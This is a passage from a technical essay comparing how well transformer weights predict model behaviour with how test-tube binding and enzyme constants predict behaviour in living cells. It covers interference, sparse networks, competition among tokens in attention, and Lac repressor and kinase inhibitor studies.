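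A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness took so much computation to measure for some kinds of weight that they measured it only for selected examples and random samples.

### Large weights can be helpful, idle or harmful

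The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". All the top continuations were now in capitals, as expected, since "IN" mostly appears in all-caps text.

Other cases show why researchers can't simply distrust large weights:

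| Source | Where its largest weights lead | Are they helpful? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for Chinese text | Pieces of Chinese characters and punctuation | Yes |
| Feature for word endings, mostly French | Arabic-script tokens | No, they are idle or harmful |
| Token "IN" | "utions" | No, it is harmful but has little effect |

Even large weights that are often active can mislead. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest incoming weights come from positions in the text. These weights reveal little about when the feature is active, because an opposite input through attention largely cancels their effect.

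The weights from "IN" show why a weight's size is a poor guide to its effectiveness. The median weight was about a third of the largest, so their squares differ only about ninefold, but the median effectiveness was about 10,000 times lower than the highest. All of these weights have the same source, so most of the difference must come from how likely the target tokens already are.

Enzyme constants are more informative than virtual weights, perhaps partly because they vary more relative to the effect of conditions. Measured kcat values differ far more between enzymes than test-tube and cell rates do for a typical *E. coli* enzyme, so an enzyme's kcat is a good guide to how it ranks among other enzymes. Virtual weights vary much less than the conditions in which they operate. This comparison is a loose inference from separate studies, because the enzyme figures describe the rate of a single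 molecule, whereas effectiveness also includes how often a weight is used.

Turner and colleagues also removed weights from the whole model in order of effectiveness, starting with the lowest:

| Share removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

Even the last of these is only about 1.4% of the 4.94 nats that training gained over random guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. But cutting the model to 1% of its virtual weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer, sharply reduced its performance.

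Measuring helpfulness directly did not get them much further. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average and 12.7% had no effect, so about 40% hurt. Most of the harmful weights did very little, and the helpful weights in the sample had a combined effect about 13 times that of the harmful ones. The most effective weights were helpful, but in the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights had similar effectiveness, so no cutoff could separate them.

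If nearly half of the weights help, a description that keeps all of them will be very long even for this tiny model. A less complete description could be much shorter, since Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness. This estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features, such as grouping tokens by language or part of speech, would reduce the number further.

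The percentages from this model may not apply to large ones. It has a single layer, while a large model has dozens, and later layers can amplify or cancel what earlier ones do. The method also takes too much computation to repeat at that scale, since a dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs to test by removal. Larger models do show some sign of the same problem. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found many virtual weights whose two features were never active together across millions of tokens, and they used co-activation statistics to reduce the influence of such weights. They suspected interference but did not test how the weights affected the model's predictions.

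### Connections checked in larger models

Before transcoders existed, researchers tried to identify which attention heads work together from weights alone. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested a score for this in GPT-2 small. To compute the score, they multiplied the matrix one head uses to write to the residual stream by the matrix a later head uses to read from it, then compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. Earlier experiments had established which pairs of heads interact when the model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Those pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones.

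The score improved greatly when Merullo and colleagues broke each head's matrix into its 64 rank-one pieces. In one head that discourages the model from repeating "John", a single piece's connection to the relevant later head was five standard deviations stronger than the average of the others. The connection had been hard to see because the other 63 pieces diluted it. Deleting the strongest pieces from the model generally weakened the effect on the later head by 7 to 14%, although deleting the piece in one of the four heads made little difference.

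The results support reading connections from weights once the weights are split into suitable pieces. But the heads were already well understood, so the researchers knew where to look. They also failed to isolate a simple channel for one of the three kinds of connection they examined, in which an early head affects a later head's keys.

WeightLens, introduced by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, applies the idea to individual transcoder features on a larger scale. It finds tokens whose connection to a feature's encoder vector is unusually strong compared with other tokens. It also finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to that vector and adds the tokens already assigned to them. It then runs each candidate token through the model by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

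WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that many features in those layers respond only in specific contexts, and suspect the way these two models encode word positions also makes features harder to describe.

The final check can catch connections that don't hold on real inputs, as it did for a feature in layer 20 of Gemma that responds to the word "all". The tokens with the strongest direct connections to this feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activated it when the researchers ran them. Its connection to a layer 18 feature that also responds to "all" was more informative. On the text "The team completed all", the layer 18 feature was one of the two largest contributors to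 the layer 20 feature.

The check can also reject connections that may be real. Another feature responds to Python code that draws graphs, and it has a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". The connection makes sense, but neither word activates the later feature on its own. The failure rates of 41 to 75% include features that have no unusually strong connections and features that need more than one token to become active, so they don't measure the share of connections that are false.

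Testing a single token with no surrounding text is closer to an experiment in a test tube than to one in a cell. Golimblevskaia and colleagues wanted tokens that activate a feature in any context, but they validated them only without context. In a separate comparison on natural text, descriptions based on a feature's most activating examples covered more of what activated the feature than WeightLens descriptions did, so some of the validated descriptions are probably incomplete. The results do show that the weights can be used to find at least one reliable trigger for many features in models with one or two billion parameters.

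Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead tested predictions about the output, using sparse autoencoder features in two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated from the weights which output tokens each feature should promote, then selected features whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "cold", "ice" and "frozen". About a quarter of features in Gemma-2-9B met their criteria, although the share depends on the cutoffs they chose.

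They then removed up to 100 of these features per layer and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. As a control, they removed another feature that was active at the same place and wrote to the residual stream with equal strength, but whose weights did not point to a coherent group. The selected feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change in score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the selected features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

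This is good evidence that a direct path from a feature to the output survives the processing in later layers. But the conditions were very favourable. Liu and Deng tested each feature only on the text where it was most active, which is like measuring an enzyme only when it has plenty of substrate. They also measured scores rather than probabilities, and the effectiveness formula shows that even a large change in the score of a very unlikely token hardly affects the model's predictions. So their experiment confirms that the weights can have the predicted effect in a large model, but doesn't show how often they do on ordinary text.

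### Single weights in sparse networks

Another way to avoid interference is to train a network with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. On a set of simple tasks, the parts of the sparse network needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense networks with a similar loss.

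Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether someone could describe what each remaining weight in the network's own MLP layers is for, as opposed to virtual weights between features. For each weight, they compared the network's predictions with and without it and collected the places in the text where the predictions differed most. They gave these to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short computer functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters. A typical function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

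To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except in the places the function picked out. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004 nats, and restoring it in those places cuts the rise to 0.00004, the function recovers 90% of the effect. They also tested restoring the weight only in the other places, which should recover very little. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second. If the second is 5%, the score is the lower of 90% and 95%, which is 90%. A weight counted as interpretable if its best function scored at least 75% and picked out no more than half of the text.

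They report that 12 to 31% of the weights in the sparse models have a single short description that identifies when they matter. The share depends heavily on how strict the test is. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on one piece of text not used to write the functions, and the percentage that passed reliably across ten such pieces.

| Model | One unseen text | Ten unseen texts |
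|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test widens the gap between sparse and dense models. In dense models, most of the apparent successes depended on which text the researchers used. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the stricter test.

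Some weights that failed may still have a clear purpose. One weight in the Python model helps keep it from closing a quotation too early. The best function using only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a quotation. A function using the previous eight tokens as well scored 0.83. Weights that respond to the meaning of a passage, or to something much earlier in it, would fail under either rule. Replacing the language model also changed the share of interpretable weights by up to about 30 percentage points.

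A successful description identifies when a weight matters but not what the weight does then. It may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the researchers tested it only on text similar to what they had used to write it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues and found evidence that the small circuits extracted from sparse models may not match how those models work.

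The results are mainly a reason not to read weights one at a time in large models. The dense models in the study are tiny by current standards, yet almost none of their weights had a description that held up. Training large models to be sparse is not practical at present. In a post about the method, its developers at OpenAI call sparse models extremely expensive to train and run, and doubt that anyone will use the method to train frontier models directly.

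### Interference compared with sticking in cells

Davis and Gruebele attributed U1A's weaker binding in cells to sticking, the combined effect of many weak attachments. Interference in a neural network is similar in that many weak connections add up, even though each is unimportant by itself. This comparison is an inference, since the studies of interference do not discuss proteins.

The two effects even have similar formulas. Hoppe and Minton's approximation for crowding, ln γi = Σ Bij cj, adds up the concentrations of all components, each multiplied by the strength of its interaction with molecule i. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the interference on feature i as

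interference = Σ (wi · wj) fj

where the sum covers all other features, fj is the activation of feature j, and wi · wj is the dot product of the two features' vectors. In the cell, the sum changes a binding constant by some factor. In the network, it is added to the feature's input, and a ReLU can remove it completely if the total stays below zero. Researchers can calculate every dot product once they have chosen a set of features, whereas most of the Bij in a cell are unknown.

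The formula also shows that interference depends on how many features the input activates. In the toy model with 100 features, the typical dot product is 0.2. If positive and negative values are equally likely, one other feature active at a strength of 1 causes interference of about 0.2, and 25 such features cause about 0.2 × √25 = 1, as large as the signal from the feature itself. The number of active features thus plays a role similar to the concentration of crowders, but it can change greatly from one token to the next, while a cell always contains a dense mixture of large molecules.

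But the assumption of random signs is often wrong, because training influences which features overlap. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appear together in Wikipedia passages, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Words that often occurred together got overlapping vectors, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" instead of interfering with it. The vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order, as they do in real language models.

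This happened most when the network had very few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Relying on related words lets a network store each word with a shorter vector. If the squared length of the vector for "Christmas" is 0.6, the word supplies only 60% of its own signal, and related words have to supply the other 40%. In the ideal case that Prieto and colleagues analyse, related words supply exactly 40%. A network that relies on related words does worse on texts that combine words in unusual ways.

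Prieto and colleagues call any overlap between features interference, including helpful links such as the one between "December" and "Christmas", which Turner and colleagues would not count as interference. Anyone who cleaned up a network's weights by removing every connection that results from overlapping vectors would also remove some that the network relies on.

Evolution may also have shaped which proteins stick to each other, but training can make overlaps useful or harmless more directly, because it adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce a single measure of error on one body of text. It offers no such protection on other inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. If so, a connection that has no effect on any ordinary text could still matter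 on text designed to exploit it. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying whether a model's goals are safe, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

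## How does competition change the effect of a fixed affinity?

A drug may bind its target as tightly in a cell as in a test tube and still reach few of the binding sites, because another molecule occupies most of them. Biochemists can calculate how much binding is lost if they know the competitor's concentration and affinity. An attention head in a transformer divides its attention among tokens by almost the same formula. The attention a token receives depends on the scores of all the other tokens, so a score calculated from the weights has no fixed effect.

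### Counting the states of a binding site

A site that two molecules compete for can be empty, hold the drug, or hold the competitor. Each state has a statistical weight, a number proportional to the share of time the site spends in it. If the empty state has a weight of 1, the drug-bound state has a weight of [L]/Kd, because that is the ratio of drug-bound to empty sites at equilibrium. The competitor-bound state likewise has a weight of [C]/Kc, where [C] is the competitor's free concentration and Kc its dissociation constant. The sum of all the weights is the partition function:

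Z = 1 + [L]/Kd + [C]/Kc

The probability of a state is its weight divided by Z, so

occupancy by the drug = ([L]/Kd) / (1 + [L]/Kd + [C]/Kc)

A drug with a Kd of 10 nM, at a free concentration of 10 nM, fills 1/(1 + 1) = 50% of the sites when no competitor is present. If a competitor is added at a free concentration 100 times the competitor's own Kd, the drug fills only 1/(1 + 1 + 100), or about 1%. The competitor fills about 98%, and about 1% are empty.

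Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by Kd turns it into the ordinary binding formula with a different constant:

apparent Kd = Kd (1 + [C]/Kc)

In the example, the apparent Kd is 1,010 nM, so the drug would have to reach that concentration to fill half of the sites again. Even a weakly binding competitor can have this effect if its concentration is high enough, because only the ratio [C]/Kc matters. A competitor at 1 mM with a Kc of 10 µM raises the apparent Kd as much as one at 100 nM with a Kc of 1 nM.

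Biochemists often need to work in the opposite direction. They test an inhibitor in a mixture that already contains a competitor, usually the enzyme's substrate, and want to know the inhibitor's own dissociation constant, Ki. What they measure is the IC50, the inhibitor concentration that halves the enzyme's rate. A competing inhibitor at concentration [I] multiplies KM by 1 + [I]/Ki, which makes the rate

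kcat[E][S] / (KM(1 + [I]/Ki) + [S])

To halve the rate, the inhibitor has to double the bottom of this fraction, so KM(1 + IC50/Ki) + [S] = 2(KM + [S]). This simplifies to

IC50 = Ki (1 + [S]/KM)

The Cheng–Prusoff correction recovers Ki by dividing a measured IC50 by 1 + [S]/KM, where [S] is the substrate concentration. If [S] equals KM, the IC50 should be twice Ki. *The Importance of the "Time Factor" for the Evaluation of Inhibition Mechanisms* reports a ratio of about two for two inhibitors of the enzyme HDAC6.

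Like the simple binding formula, the correction requires the free concentration. *Binding Curve Viewer* explains that this is close to the total only when there is much more inhibitor than protein. In a tube with 100 nM of protein, an inhibitor can't fill half of the sites until its total concentration reaches at least 50 nM, even if its Ki is 1 nM. The correction also covers only the competitors the experimenter includes in the formula.

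### Kinase inhibitors and the cell's ATP

Kinases are enzymes that transfer a phosphate group from ATP to another molecule. Most drugs that inhibit them bind in the pocket that holds ATP, so they compete with ATP. *Quantitative, Wide-Spectrum Kinase Profiling in Live Cells* (Vasta, Corona and colleagues, 2018) reports that cells contain 1 to 10 mM of ATP and that most kinases have a KM for it of 10 to 100 µM. Putting these ranges into the Cheng–Prusoff formula gives an IC50 between 11 and about 1,000 times Ki. A drug with a Ki of 10 nM could therefore need a concentration from 110 nM to 10 µM to inhibit half of its target in a cell.

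Vasta and colleagues measured drug binding in living human cells with a fluorescent probe that the drug displaces. Many of them worked at Promega, the company whose reagents they used. They tested the cancer drug crizotinib on 178 kinases at 1 µM, about its peak concentration in patients' blood. Based on published test-tube Kd values, it should have filled at least half of the binding sites on 69 of the kinases, but in the cells it did so on only 13. For a second drug, dasatinib, at 100 nM, the predicted number was 44 and the measured number was 22.

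Competition also changed which kinases the drug bound best. The predictions below come from the simple formula without a competitor.

| Kinase | Test-tube Kd (nM) | Predicted occupancy at 1 µM | Occupancy in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPHB6 | 6 | 99% | Under 10% |
| LCK | 30 | 97% | Under 10% |
| CASK | 140 | 88% | High |
| MuSK | 230 | 81% | High |
| TYRO3 | 800 | 56% | High |

To test whether ATP was responsible, they blocked the cells' ATP production, which removed 90 to 95% of the ATP and left the outer membrane intact. Crizotinib then bound LCK and EPHB6 at lower concentrations. When they made the membrane leaky, which removed even more ATP, the drug's Kd fell to 70 nM for LCK and 14 nM for EPHB6, close to the test-tube values. ATP added to the leaky cells bound to both kinases. Removing ATP made almost no difference for MuSK, and they detected no ATP binding to it.

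The formula can be hard to apply even when the competitor is known, as with the kinase MuSK. Its reported KM for ATP is 14 µM when it is active but more than 3,000 µM when it is inactive. At 3 mM ATP, the drug's apparent Kd would rise 215-fold for the active form and at most twofold for the inactive one. Vasta and colleagues suspect that MuSK was inactive in the kidney cell line they used, and suggest repeating the test in muscle cells.

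The evidence that competition from ATP explains the difference is strong for LCK and EPHB6. Extending that explanation to the whole drop from 69 kinases to 13 is more speculative, because this kind of test was described for only three kinases. Some of the drop may have other causes, such as the use of isolated pieces of kinases in many test-tube studies. Conditions in the cell also don't always make a drug more selective. An experimental inhibitor that was 20 times more selective for the kinase DDR1 than for its relative DDR2 in the test tube was much less selective in cells.

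The probe also competes with the drug, and the Cheng–Prusoff relationship helped correct for this. Repeating the measurement at several probe concentrations and extrapolating to zero probe gave an apparent Kd of 0.5 nM for dasatinib on DDR1. This removes the effect of the probe, but not of any competition from ATP.

### A genome full of weak sites

ATP competes with a drug for binding sites. A molecule can also spend less time at one site because it binds to others, as the Lac repressor of *E. coli* does. This protein switches off the genes for digesting lactose by binding to a short stretch of DNA called an operator, where it blocks RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into messenger RNA. But the repressor also binds weakly to DNA of any sequence, and the bacterium's genome is 4.6 million base pairs long, so the operator competes with about 4.6 million weak sites.

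Phillips, Belliveau and colleagues (2018), in *Figure 1 Theory Meets Figure 2 Experiments*, derive the effect on the gene from a partition function. In the simplest case, with one operator and a promoter (the site where polymerase binds) that is rarely occupied, the result is

expression = 1 / (1 + (R/N) e^(−Δε/kT))

Expression is the gene's activity as a share of its activity without any repressor. R is the number of repressors in the cell, N is the number of weak sites, and Δε is the repressor's energy on the operator minus its energy on a weak site. kT is the thermal energy, the natural unit for such differences. The 1 is the weight of the free operator, and the other term is the weight of the operator with a repressor on it. That second weight rises with R, because any of the repressors can bind the operator, and falls with N, because each repressor could be on more weak sites instead.

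In *Quantitative dissection of the simple repression input–output function*, Garcia and Phillips (2011) tested the formula on strains with different operators and different numbers of repressors. They fitted the energies in this table, and the percentages follow from the formula.

| Operator | Δε (kT) | Expression with 10 repressors | With 100 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oid | −17.0 | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.02% |
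| O1 | −15.3 | 9.4% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| O2 | −13.9 | 30% | 4.1% | 0.42% |
| O3 | −9.7 | 97% | 74% | 22% |

The formula needs only one fitted number for each operator. Garcia and Phillips used it to predict how many repressors each strain contained, then checked the predictions by measuring the repressor with antibodies. Their measurements covered a nearly 10,000-fold range of expression and a roughly 100-fold range of repressor numbers. Phillips and colleagues describe a version that fits each operator's energy at a single repressor number and predicts expression at all the others.

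The weak sites matter because there are so many of them. *In vivo and in vitro consistency of thermodynamic models for transcription regulation* (Landman, Georgiev and colleagues, 2019) collects test-tube measurements that put the repressor's Kd at about 0.05 nM for O1 and 0.15 mM for a weak site, a three-millionfold difference. One molecule in a bacterium is roughly 1 nM, so the 4.6 million weak sites amount to about 4.6 mM, which is 30 times their Kd. About 30 repressors are therefore bound to weak sites for every free one, and the apparent Kd for O1 rises from 0.05 nM to about 1.5 nM. The energy that Garcia and Phillips fitted in living cells corresponds to about 1 nM. Someone who used the test-tube Kd and assumed that all 10 repressors were free would predict 0.5% expression instead of 9.4%.

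A few strong competing sites have a different effect from millions of weak ones. In *Tuning transcriptional regulation through signaling*, Razo-Mejia, Barnes and colleagues (2018) calculated what would happen if a cell with 260 repressors also contained decoys, extra sites that bind the repressor as strongly as Oid but control no gene. With fewer than 260 decoys, enough repressors are left over that little changes. With 500, the decoys hold nearly all the repressors, and a gene controlled by O3 is not repressed. Phillips and colleagues report that experiments with extra binding sites on small rings of DNA agreed with predictions of this kind without further fitting.

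A good fit doesn't prove that the fitted energies describe binding. The formula assumes equilibrium, but copying a gene is not an equilibrium process. In their supplement, Phillips and colleagues find that polymerase starts copying too soon after binding for that binding to reach equilibrium. The formula still works for the ratio of expression with and without repressor, as long as polymerase rarely binds. They also show that a model without the equilibrium assumption produces a curve of the same shape, with an effective constant in place of the true Kd.

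Landman and colleagues therefore compared the fitted energies with independent test-tube measurements of binding, adjusted to common salt conditions. The last column gives the difference in energy as a difference in affinity.

| Operator | Test tube (kT) | Living cells (kT) | Difference in affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oid | −16.9 | −17.0 | 1.1-fold |
| O1 | −14.8 | −15.3 | 1.6-fold |
| O2 | −14.7 | −13.9 | 2.2-fold |
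| O3 | −7.5 | −9.7 | 9-fold |

The agreement is good for the three stronger operators. For O3, only two test-tube studies were available, and weak binding is hard to measure precisely.

This is a better match than the one for U1A, whose Kd for its RNA rose about fortyfold in the cytoplasm. Landman and colleagues explain that the repressor is almost never free in the cell, so the relevant comparison is between a repressor on the operator and one on other DNA. The crowded surroundings should affect both in much the same way, so an affinity expressed as the difference between these two bound states carries over from the test tube to the cell. A Kd compares a bound molecule with a free one, and crowding may not affect those two states equally.

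Test-tube and cell measurements do not agree for every repressor. *In vitro transcription accurately predicts lac repressor phenotype in vivo* describes an earlier study of a hybrid repressor, part Lac repressor and part another protein, in which the two differed more than 25-fold. Many weak binding sites competing for the repressor could produce a gap that large, but the cause remains unknown.

### Attention as competition among tokens

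An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which is the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

attention to token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

The denominator of the attention softmax has the form of a partition function, with the score in place of −Δε/kT. The formula describes a single molecule that is always on one of n sites. By this formula, one Lac repressor in a cell with a single O1 operator spends about 49% of its time on that operator, and a token with a score of 15.3 would receive 49% of the attention if 4.6 million other tokens had scores of 0. This correspondence is an inference from the formulas.

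Suppose a token has an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. Since e^5 is about 148, the first token receives 148/(148 + 9), or 94% of the attention. With 999 other tokens at 0, it receives only 13%, because many weak competitors together outweigh it, as the genome's weak sites do. With nine other tokens, one of which scores 8, its share is 5%, much as a single strong competitor such as ATP displaces a drug. The token's own score is 5 in all three cases. To keep 94% of the attention against 99,999 other tokens at 0, it would need a score of about 14.3.

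A researcher who wants to explain a score usually breaks it into a sum of terms and asks how much each one matters. Suppose that removing one term lowers a token's score by d and leaves the other scores unchanged. The token's entry in the sum shrinks from e^s to e^(s−d). If its share of attention was a, the whole sum shrinks to a fraction

f = 1 − a + a e^(−d)

of what it was. The token's new share is a e^(−d)/f, and the share of every other token is divided by f. Removing one term therefore changes the head's attention to every token. Here is the effect of removing a term worth 3 from the token with a score of 5:

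| Rivals | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0 | 94% | 45% |
| 999 at 0 | 13% | 0.7% |
| Eight at 0, one at 8 | 5% | 0.2% |

In the first case, each rival's share rises almost tenfold, from 0.6% to 6.1%. In the second, each rival's share is tiny and grows by only about 14% in relative terms.

Removing a term that adds the same amount to every token's score does not change attention. Suppose a token has a score of 5, made up of a 4 that every token receives and a 1 specific to that token. Ranking the terms by size would put the 4 first, although only the 1 gives the token an advantage.

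### Are skip-trigrams readable from the weights?

Competition was central to a dispute about the simplest transformers, which have one attention layer and no MLP. Elhage and colleagues had described such a model as a collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams that anyone can read directly from the weights. A bigram is a rule that one token makes another more likely to come next. A skip-trigram also involves an earlier token. For example, if "keep" appears somewhere before "in", the next token is more likely to be "mind". One table calculated from the weights gives the attention score between every pair of tokens, and another gives how attending to each token affects the output.

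A critic objected that this is mathematically false, because the model can do things that no set of independent skip-trigrams can. The counterexample uses only the four strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The correct letter after Q depends on the first two letters together, and knowing only one of these letters leaves T and F equally likely.

A set of skip-trigrams would have to give each earlier letter a fixed score for T over F and add up the scores. A and C would need a positive total, and so would B and D, so the sum over all four letters would have to be positive. But A and D would need a negative total, and so would B and C, so the same sum would also have to be negative. A constant score from Q does not help, because it adds the same amount to both sums.

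A one-layer transformer can solve the task with two heads. At Q, the first head has a very high attention score for B, a very low one for A, and a score of 0 for C and D. If B is present, it takes nearly all the attention, and the head is built to write nothing. If B is absent, the head attends to C or D and writes T or F respectively. The second head swaps the scores for A and B, so it writes nothing if A is present. If A is absent, it writes F for C and T for D. The first head's table correctly shows that C promotes T, but that entry alone doesn't show that B can stop this effect.

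The critic concluded that the weights of such a model cannot be understood one by one, because the meaning of a score depends on the other scores and on which tokens appear together in real text. More realistically, a head might suggest nouns in news articles but do nothing in Python files, where its attention goes to Python keywords. The table would still list the noun rules as if they applied everywhere.

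One of the framework's authors replied by comparing skip-trigrams to proteins. Proteins have fixed binding affinities, and one that binds more tightly can block another. It still isn't wrong to describe proteins by their affinities, as long as one remembers that they compete. The author argued that skip-trigrams compete for attention in the same way, but conceded not having expected competition to produce the kind of behaviour the counterexample revealed.

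The reply also distinguished a table of affinities from a list of which proteins block which in practice. The list is simpler, but it covers only observed mixtures. Researchers can use the table to predict what happens in an unfamiliar mixture, and if they know which proteins are present, they can work out the list from it. Researchers who worry about how a model will behave on unusual inputs therefore have a reason to prefer the table.

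Both sides have a point, but about different claims. The objection shows that a table entry has no fixed effect on the output. It doesn't show that the tables leave anything out, since in a one-layer model the two tables, the softmax formula and the effects of token position fully determine what attention does on any text. The Lac repressor supports the reply. Garcia and Phillips predicted repression from a few fixed energies, but they also needed the number of repressors and the size of the reservoir. Predicting attention from a score table likewise requires the list of tokens in the text.

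### Tracing scores in deeper models

In deeper models, a head compares vectors that earlier layers have already processed, so a table of token pairs no longer works. Researchers can still break a score into interactions between smaller parts. Bushnaq and colleagues used the rank-one pieces from their parameter decomposition. A score is then a sum with one term for every pair of a query piece and a key piece:

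term = (query piece's activation) × (overlap of the two writing vectors) × (key piece's activation)

They call the whole term the data-dependent interaction strength, because both activations depend on the text. The static interaction strength is the overlap scaled by the lengths of the two reading vectors, which the weights alone determine. Their model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so each pair of pieces has a separate static strength for every distance between the tokens.

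The overlap alone doesn't determine whether a pair of pieces raises or lowers the score, because a piece's activation can be positive or negative. If the overlap is −2, activations of 3 and 1 contribute −6, but activations of 3 and −1 contribute +6. To choose a sign for each piece, Bushnaq and colleagues run the model on text and take the sign of the piece's average activation on tokens where that piece matters. They admit that this is cheating slightly. The static measure is calculated almost entirely from weights, but it needs data to establish whether an interaction attracts or repels attention.

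The measure worked well on its easiest case, attention to recent tokens, which several heads share. In the model's second layer, it identified a query piece and a key piece that interact strongly over short distances. Both pieces matter on more than 96% of tokens, so their static interaction strength is nearly always relevant. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect.

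A second interaction was harder to predict. The same query piece interacts with a key piece that matters on 16% of tokens and responds to punctuation, line breaks and a few common words. Almost every head showed this interaction, and its strength varied with distance. On real text, one head kept attending to such tokens far back, while others did so noticeably only over shorter distances. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that contributions from other pairs may outcompete this one. Their two measures don't include this competition because both describe scores before the softmax.

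Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break attention scores into contributions from pairs of features instead. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that carried the name forward seemed to attend to any name, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", only where these heads compute their scores, the model stopped repeating the name and produced common names for aunts.

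Here too, the terms explain a score but not the resulting share of attention. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why a head attended to one token may require explaining why it didn't attend to others. Their method calculates the terms, including negative ones, for every token, but a person still has to search them for the competing tokens that matter.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for competition between tokens when they estimate a signal's effect on attention. For a head that attends to a chosen token, they list every signal that an earlier part of the model could send to the head. They estimate how much each signal raises the token's share of attention after the softmax, which includes all the competing tokens. Then they remove the signals one at a time, starting with the largest estimated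 effect and recalculating the share after each removal, until the share falls below a threshold. This method gives no credit to a signal that raises all tokens' scores equally, whereas ranking signals by their contribution to the chosen token's score would.

This method's predecessor used a linear approximation based on scores alone. On the "John and Mary" task, the new method reduced the average number of connections in a traced circuit from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B. The removed connections were unnecessary by the method's own test, which checks whether the remaining signals account for the head's attention. But Franco and colleagues also changed how they define a signal, pairing each earlier part of the model with a single direction that the head reads. The totals reflect both changes, so we can't tell from them how much of the reduction came from counting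 rivals.

### Where attention and binding differ

A binding site can be empty, but softmax always distributes all of a head's attention. If a drug and its competitor are each at a concentration equal to their dissociation constant, each fills a third of the sites. Diluting both tenfold reduces this to about 8% each and leaves 83% of the sites empty. If a head has only two tokens to attend to and their scores are equal, each receives 50% of the attention, however low the scores are. A head can approximate an empty state by attending to a token from which it copies almost nothing, often the first token in the text. The Lac repressor resembles a head more closely than a drug does, because it is nearly always bound to some piece of DNA.

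Binding also uses up molecules. A repressor bound to a decoy can't bind to an operator at the same time, which is why 500 decoys can disable 260 repressors. But any number of heads and later tokens can attend to the same token without leaving less of it for the others. Tokens compete only within one head, with the other tokens available to the same query.

The largest difference is that a transformer computes its queries and keys from context. The repressor's energy on O1 stays the same when a cell gains extra operators. In a one-layer model, a token's key is similarly fixed, apart from the effect of its position. In later layers, the key of "Sally" depends on whether "Aunt" came before it, so changing one word can alter the scores as well as the set of competing tokens. MuSK's affinity for ATP also varies, depending on whether the kinase is active, but biochemists could measure its two forms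 separately. A key in a later layer can differ with every text, so researchers have to run the model to find it.

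## Can a constant be measured or corrected inside the working system?

Competition and crowding can shift a constant so far that biochemists sometimes measure binding or catalysis in living cells instead of in a test tube. These values include the effects of everything else in the cell, so they predict some of its behaviour better, but they depend on the conditions of the measurement. Interpretability researchers similarly correct virtual weights using records of which features are active together on real text, and the corrected weights depend on which text they use.

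### Binding in a living cell

In *Quantitative In Vivo Fluorescence Cross-Correlation Analyses Highlight the Importance of Competitive Effects*, Sadaie, Harada and colleagues (2014) measured dissociation constants in HeLa cells for pairs of proteins in the EGFR–Ras–ERK pathway, which relays growth signals from the cell's surface to its nucleus. They labelled one protein in each pair green and the other red, then aimed lasers at a spot of about 0.58 cubic micrometres, which holds about 35 labelled molecules at a concentration of 0.1 µM.

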